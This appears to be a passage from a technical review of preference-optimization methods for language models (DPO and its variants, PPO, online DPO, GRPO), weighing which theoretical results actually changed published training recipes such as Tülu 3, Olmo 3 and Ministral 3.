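In their experiments, implicit rewards often did worse than separate reward models on data similar to the training data and when the wording changed, as in paraphrases. Implicit rewards did about as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code. A general difficulty in learning to judge responses wouldn't obviously explain this pattern.

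Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that a language model must learn to generate good responses before its implicit reward can recognize them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The model learned to distinguish correct routes from incorrect ones using its implicit reward, but failed to generate correct routes.

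This is possible because of how the implicit reward is defined. With β = 0.1, the odds of a correct response need to rise only by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, to give it a one-point lead over incorrect responses. If the reference model gives a correct response once in a billion samples, the new policy still gives one only about once in 45,000.

This weakens only the simplest version of the generation-verification argument. Ranking responses correctly is easier than matching every reward difference, but the policy is optimal only if the differences match exactly. To match them, DPO still has to learn the value of each early token.

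### How large the advantage is in practice

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same preference datasets, using Tülu 2 models and a broad set of tests. PPO's advantage was at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data mattered more, with gains of up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness. These maximums come from different categories, so they aren't shares of one total gain, but a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from improving the preference data than from switching to PPO. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by as much as 5 points and other scores very little.

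## Which theoretical results changed how models are trained?

A theorem can lead developers to train models differently, or it can explain why an existing practice works. The first is more likely if the theorem came before the practice, a training report or its authors cite the theorem, and the change matches the theorem's implications for training.

The derivation of DPO, a short mathematical argument from a university, meets all three criteria for having changed how people train models, because developers adopted the loss within months and training reports still cite the paper when they use it. Later theorems about DPO's flaws and how to repair them have a much weaker record of changing practice.

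### Length normalization

Lambert lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B alongside Llama 3 Instruct among the popular models that used DPO or a variant. For Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers also published what they tried. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), they tested ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only length-normalized DPO improved overall on the checkpoint they started from. Its loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

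−log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|)·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The Tülu developers took this idea from the SimPO paper by Meng, Xia and Chen, who aimed to remove a length bias. Others then took it from Tülu 3. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses the loss following the recommendation in Tülu 3. Lambert reports that Liquid AI used it for LFM2 in late 2025, and the developers of *Limite 1B* (2026) trained their model with it for one pass over the data.

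This change doesn't follow from any of the theorems discussed so far, and it departs from the derivation of DPO. The four larger models in *When Data is the Algorithm* were trained with β = 5. After division by the response's length, this multiplies the log-ratio by 0.025 for a response of 200 tokens and by 0.005 for one of 1,000. In effect, β varies with the length of the response, so minimizing the loss no longer gives the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, even with unlimited data. Developers adopted the change because it did better in tests, so university research influenced training here through an experiment rather than a theorem.

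### Olmo 3 and pairs with a large quality gap

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of models from the Allen Institute. After pretraining, the models go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks with checkable answers. In most DPO pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

The developers tested the DPO stage on models with seven billion parameters. The scores below are averages over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

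| Experiment | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the pairs | Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.3 |
| | Then more fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 64.5 |
| | Then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |
| What to do before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 |
| | Then DPO | 72.7 |
| | Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| | Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

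Training a model to imitate the preferred responses lowered every score, but training it to contrast them with worse responses helped. The second experiment included only one evaluation of each model, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

The Olmo developers credit the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. It holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either one. They supported it mainly with experiments, but also proved a version for logistic regression. Of the work published since DPO, this comes closest to meeting all three conditions. But as Lambert notes, the SmolLM3 developers independently chose the same pair of Qwen models, so the practice would probably have appeared without the paper.

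Other theory fits practice less well. Sun and colleagues concluded from their bound that annotators should compare responses fairly close in reward. The Olmo developers found the opposite when they built pairs with a GPT judge. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1 and updating the models that wrote the responses gave worse results than their older dataset, and they suspected that the responses had become too similar. They then made sure that weak models always contributed, and took the worst response as the rejected one, which they call critical to the quality of the pairs. However, Sun and colleagues want to measure reward differences accurately, whereas a developer mainly needs a clear direction in which to improve the model.

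Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that pairs of independently written responses follow the Bradley-Terry model, which partly explains why such pairs suit DPO. To discourage long answers, the Olmo developers also limited the difference in length between paired chat responses to 100 tokens. The result still holds with this filter, because the filter treats both orders of a pair alike. But Pukdee and colleagues published in 2026, after Olmo 3, so their work can't have inspired the recipe.

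The Olmo developers found that DPO's performance could fall as the number of comparisons grew, so they trained for one pass over the data and tuned that number along with the learning rate. They cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues for the theory behind early stopping, which directly links a theorem to a training recipe. However, they kept DPO instead of adopting the squared loss recommended in that paper.

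### Fresh responses

Mistral used online DPO to train its 3, 8 and 14 billion parameter Ministral 3 models (*Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model takes both as input and predicts which is better. Mistral's researchers found that this improved alignment with human preferences significantly over supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO.

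Fresh sampling was particularly useful against responses that never end. Whenever a sampled response fell into an infinite loop, the training code counted it as the loser. Offline DPO has little chance to penalize this model's loops because a fixed dataset from other models is unlikely to contain them, which is an example of the coverage problem. But the Ministral researchers cite an experimental paper for their method, Guo and colleagues' 2024 study of online feedback from AI models. They cite none of the theorems on coverage, exploration or pessimism.

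The researchers also replaced the usual label of "winner" or "loser" with the probability p that the reward model gives to the first response. If h is the gap between the two log-ratios, the loss becomes

−p·log σ(βh) − (1 − p)·log σ(−βh).

As with repeated labels for one pair, the best gap is then finite whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Mistral therefore removed the flaw that motivated IPO while keeping the logistic loss. The researchers say they also adjusted the reward model's temperature to calibrate p and rescaled β, both to stabilize training. They don't cite Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, so they seem to have solved the same problem separately.

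*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of offline DPO, so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses. Coverage theorems support this reasoning, but OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, before the theorems were proved. Meta and Anthropic also collected comparisons in repeated rounds before most of the theory on online DPO existed. Theorists later explained why training on responses from the current policy helps and when it might not.

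Rufus-Air also shows how little influence identifiability results have had. Its length penalty lowers the score of an over-long response only if the raw score is positive. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine where the reward's zero point lies for that prompt. A reward model trained on them could therefore give two equally good, over-long answers to different prompts scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and only the first would be penalized. The harm is unclear, because a trained network may place its zero points fairly consistently across prompts, but the comparisons don't guarantee this.

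### Supervised losses

Three papers from May 2024 showed that adding a supervised loss to DPO can act as a form of pessimism. ORPO, a preference method published two months earlier, already included a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that adding a supervised loss can also do harm. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred responses, then trained it with ORPO. Including the supervised loss in ORPO lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 13.4%. With ASFT, a similar method, it lowered the win rate from 16.4% to 11.4%. The supervised loss had at least as much weight as the preference loss in these runs, so a smaller weight might still help. The researchers didn't test the supervised loss with DPO.

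Developers also use supervised training as an anchor in other ways. When reinforcement learning became unstable, the Limite developers inserted short stages of supervised fine-tuning and averaged the weights from before and after each stage. *EngGPT2* (2026) averages the weights of its supervised and preference-trained models. Both methods limit the policy's distance from an earlier policy, much as theorists recommend, but the developers give practical reasons for using them.

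EngGPT2's preference stage uses Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO designed to control whether the probability of the preferred response rises or falls. EngGPT2's developers chose this method because SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 had used it. Length normalization also spread from one training recipe to the next.

### What the TRL library offers

Many open recipes, including EngGPT2, rely on TRL, a free training library from Hugging Face. The August 2026 version of TRL's *DPO Trainer* page lists 15 losses, and the default is still the original logistic loss. The alternatives include IPO, the length-normalized loss and an approximate version of a self-play method for finding a Nash equilibrium, but not χPO or AuxDPO.

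Users can also combine losses. The page gives a recipe for Mixed Preference Optimization, with weights of 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad, and 1 for a supervised loss. Lambert reports that NVIDIA used a method of the same name for Nemotron 3 in December 2025, combining DPO with the classification loss. The supervised loss in TRL trains on preferred responses, while the one in the theoretical method averages over responses from the reference model, so the proven guarantee doesn't cover TRL's version.

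TRL also has trainers for online DPO, Nash-MD and XPO, the method with an exploration bonus. Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* credits Xie, Foster and their co-authors. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview marks all three as experimental, but it marks PPO the same way, so the label is weak evidence of whether a method works. The existence of a trainer also doesn't show that anyone used the method to train a model for release.

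### The verdicts

The following table applies the three conditions to the main results. "Origin" refers to the institutions of the researchers.

| Result | Origin | Nearest practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of DPO | University | DPO in many open models | Changed practice |
| IPO | Company | Early stopping and soft labels, with the logistic loss | Explained practice; its own loss is available in TRL |
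| Supervised term as pessimism | Both | Supervised losses and stages added for stability | Explained practice |
| Coverage and on-policy theorems | Both | Online DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model | Explained practice |
| Exploration bonus | Both | Ordinary sampling from the current policy | Available in TRL, no clear influence |
| χPO and other new pessimistic losses | Both | Low learning rates and few passes over the data | No clear influence |
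| Nash learning | Both | Reward models that read two responses together | Available in TRL, no clear influence |
| Identifiability | Mainly universities | Losses that use only score differences | Explained practice |
| AuxDPO | Mainly universities | None | No clear influence |

In two of these rows, the practice closely resembles the theory. Mistral's reward model takes two responses together as input, like the preference model in Nash learning, so it could represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). But Mistral then trains with the DPO loss, which fits one score per response to the reward model's predictions and so can't reproduce a cycle. The losses in the identifiability row predate the theory about language models, because statisticians have long modeled paired comparisons using differences between scores.

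IPO is the hardest case to judge. It was published early, the Olmo developers cite it, and the TRL library includes it. If the Olmo developers had adopted its squared loss as a result, IPO would have counted as a theoretical result that changed how models are trained. It might also have counted if the paper had recommended early stopping instead of a new loss, although developers of neural networks have used early stopping for decades.

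### Quantities that developers can't measure

Many of the unused results require information that no developer has, such as how well the data cover the optimal policy. DPO training for the Olmo reasoning models used 200,000 prompts from 21 datasets, with responses from two Qwen models. Measuring coverage there would require comparing the probabilities of long responses under the Qwen models with their probabilities under the optimal policy, which nobody can compute.

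The bounds are also too large to guide practice. χPO's bound is proportional to e^(2R)·√(C*·log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Suppose rewards have a range of R = 1 and coverage is excellent, with C* = 2. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 78 billion. With n = 200,000 comparisons, the bound is about 6,500, ignoring constants, although no policy can lose more than 1. Bringing it down to 1 would take more than eight trillion comparisons. A finer measure of complexity would lower these numbers, but they would have to fall by many orders of magnitude before the bound could help a developer choose a dataset.

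The bounds can also wrongly suggest that more data will improve a model. They shrink with every additional comparison from the same source, whereas Olmo's DPO models could get worse. Both can be true because the theorems describe a policy that minimizes the loss exactly, and in practice more data also means more training steps. The theorems therefore can't help a developer choose when to stop training. The Olmo developers instead compared nine mixtures of prompts, varied the learning rate and dataset size, and read sample answers. In one test, adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding, which would have been hard to predict from any of these bounds.

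### Losses after equal tuning

Even when a theorem's assumptions can be measured, a method based on it must be compared with a carefully tuned version of the method the theorem criticizes. Gorbatovski and colleagues, at the company T-Tech, compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each and reporting the best result. The table shows win rates for summaries by a three-billion-parameter Llama model and Arena-Hard scores for an eight-billion-parameter one trained on general chat.

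| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3 billion parameters | Arena-Hard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
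| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss also pushes each score up or down on its own. On the larger model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. None of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four would have separated the scores more clearly. The pattern also held on Mistral 7B, but results were mixed on a three-billion-parameter model trained on chat.

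Differences within the pairwise group were small. IPO and DPO were almost equal on both measures, and SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is close to the margin of error. Tuning had a larger effect than most changes of loss. Adding a β to ASFT, which originally has none, and tuning it raised its win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, while the best and worst tuned losses differed by 5.4 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation that uses the same fact as the identifiability results. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Pairwise losses ignore this constant, but pointwise losses change it, which may use up some of the network's capacity without improving how it ranks responses. They call this a hypothesis, although further experiments support it.

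These results are evidence against the many papers that claim a better loss after a less careful comparison. They are weaker evidence against the theory of pessimism, because the study covers neither χPO nor PEPO and uses only fixed datasets. Its tuning also removes the badly chosen settings that χPO protected against. A developer who can do 24 runs per loss doesn't need that protection, but it might help one who can train a large model only once.

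### Small experiments and large models

Huang and colleagues' tests of χPO and Shi and colleagues' tests of misspecification used models with at most about a billion parameters. Experiments on small models can miss a benefit that appears in larger ones, or suggest one that disappears. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the clear advantage of pairwise losses appeared in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Online DPO clearly improved the chat benchmark results of Mistral's reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It brought no significant gain on public benchmarks to the model with 3 billion, although that model did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

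For a large developer, trying an unfamiliar loss also takes engineering time that could go into data. Lambert thinks the base model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. If this is right, developers have a reason to ignore even a correct theorem about losses when the expected gain is one or two points.

### The move to checkable answers

While theorists were working on fixes for DPO, many developers shifted their effort to a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, where the program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests. Developers can use the result as the reward, so they need neither preference comparisons nor a learned reward model.

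The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in a 2024 DeepSeek paper. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, which replaces PPO's critic. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which shows how to reproduce published methods in TRL, opens with a long series of GRPO recipes. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known models trained with GRPO, used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic.

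This change makes much of the theory irrelevant to these tasks. There are no comparisons to fit a Bradley-Terry model to, and the reward is known, so identifiability is not a concern. Regularization matters less because its main purpose was to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Of the first nine recipes in the index that set β, six set it to 0 and three to 0.001. The Olmo developers also dropped the KL penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

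Over-optimization can still occur when the reward covers only part of what people want. When the Olmo developers trained a model only on checkable instructions, such as limits on the form of an answer, the model got better at following them, but its general chat scores fell. Adding other tasks, including chat with responses scored by another language model, prevented the drop.

The theoretical problem of exploration remains largely unsolved. Online DPO learns nothing when both sampled responses are equally bad, and GRPO learns nothing when every response in a group gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The Olmo developers discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. This avoids wasting computation on useless updates, but it doesn't make the model more likely to find a rare solution. Research on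 exploration may therefore help more on such hard problems than in ordinary chat training.

Preference optimization is still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, DPO raised the model's score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. The Ministral researchers ran online DPO after GRPO on their reasoning models because these models were weaker in conversation.

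DPO also still needs much less compute than methods that generate responses during training. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team used 20 groups of GPUs to generate responses and eight to train on them, yet the training GPUs spent 75% of their time waiting. Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and suggests that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

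### The value of ruling out explanations

A theorem can also show developers which experiments are unlikely to solve a problem. Training reports would reveal little of this influence, because they seldom mention experiments that developers decided not to try.

Several results could help developers diagnose training problems. If a DPO model lags behind one trained with reinforcement learning, the equivalence theorems give the developer reason to look for a difference in the model classes, data or optimization rather than credit reinforcement learning itself. Gopalan and colleagues' example is a reason not to simply collect more comparisons in the same proportions. If unsafe answers become more common during training, Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests examining the preference pairs before the learning rate.

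The equivalence theorems have clearly influenced research, at least. Swamy and colleagues started from their own equivalence theorem when they looked for the source of the reward model's advantage, and one of their tests suggests that generating more responses of the same kind helps little. That is useful to a developer with a limited budget, though it comes from the experiment that the theorem prompted, not from the theorem itself.

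A theorem rules out an explanation only under its own assumptions, and large training runs violate most of them. The theoretical results are therefore most useful for listing what could be wrong, but a developer can't use them to determine which of those causes matters most in a particular model.

### Closed training recipes

All these conclusions rest on recipes that developers chose to publish. The companies with the strongest models disclose little about how they use preferences, and Lambert can only hypothesize about why DPO seems so rare among them. Google DeepMind researchers wrote the papers on IPO and Nash learning, and Microsoft researchers worked on XPO and χPO. Their employers could be using these methods without having said so.

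The open recipes may also be a biased sample. Groups that publish everything often have smaller budgets, which favours simple methods over careful online exploration. A large company with many annotators and repeated rounds of comparisons is closer to the setting that the exploration theorems describe. It also has more reason to want a method that needs fewer labels.

Citations measure influence imperfectly, even in open reports. A developer may pick up an idea from a colleague or a library without citing its source, or cite a theorem only after choosing a method by experiment. The missing citations are therefore stronger evidence against a large, widespread influence than against a small one. To show that a result such as χPO had changed practice, a developer would need to publish a full-scale comparison with well-tuned DPO and then release the model trained with χPO.
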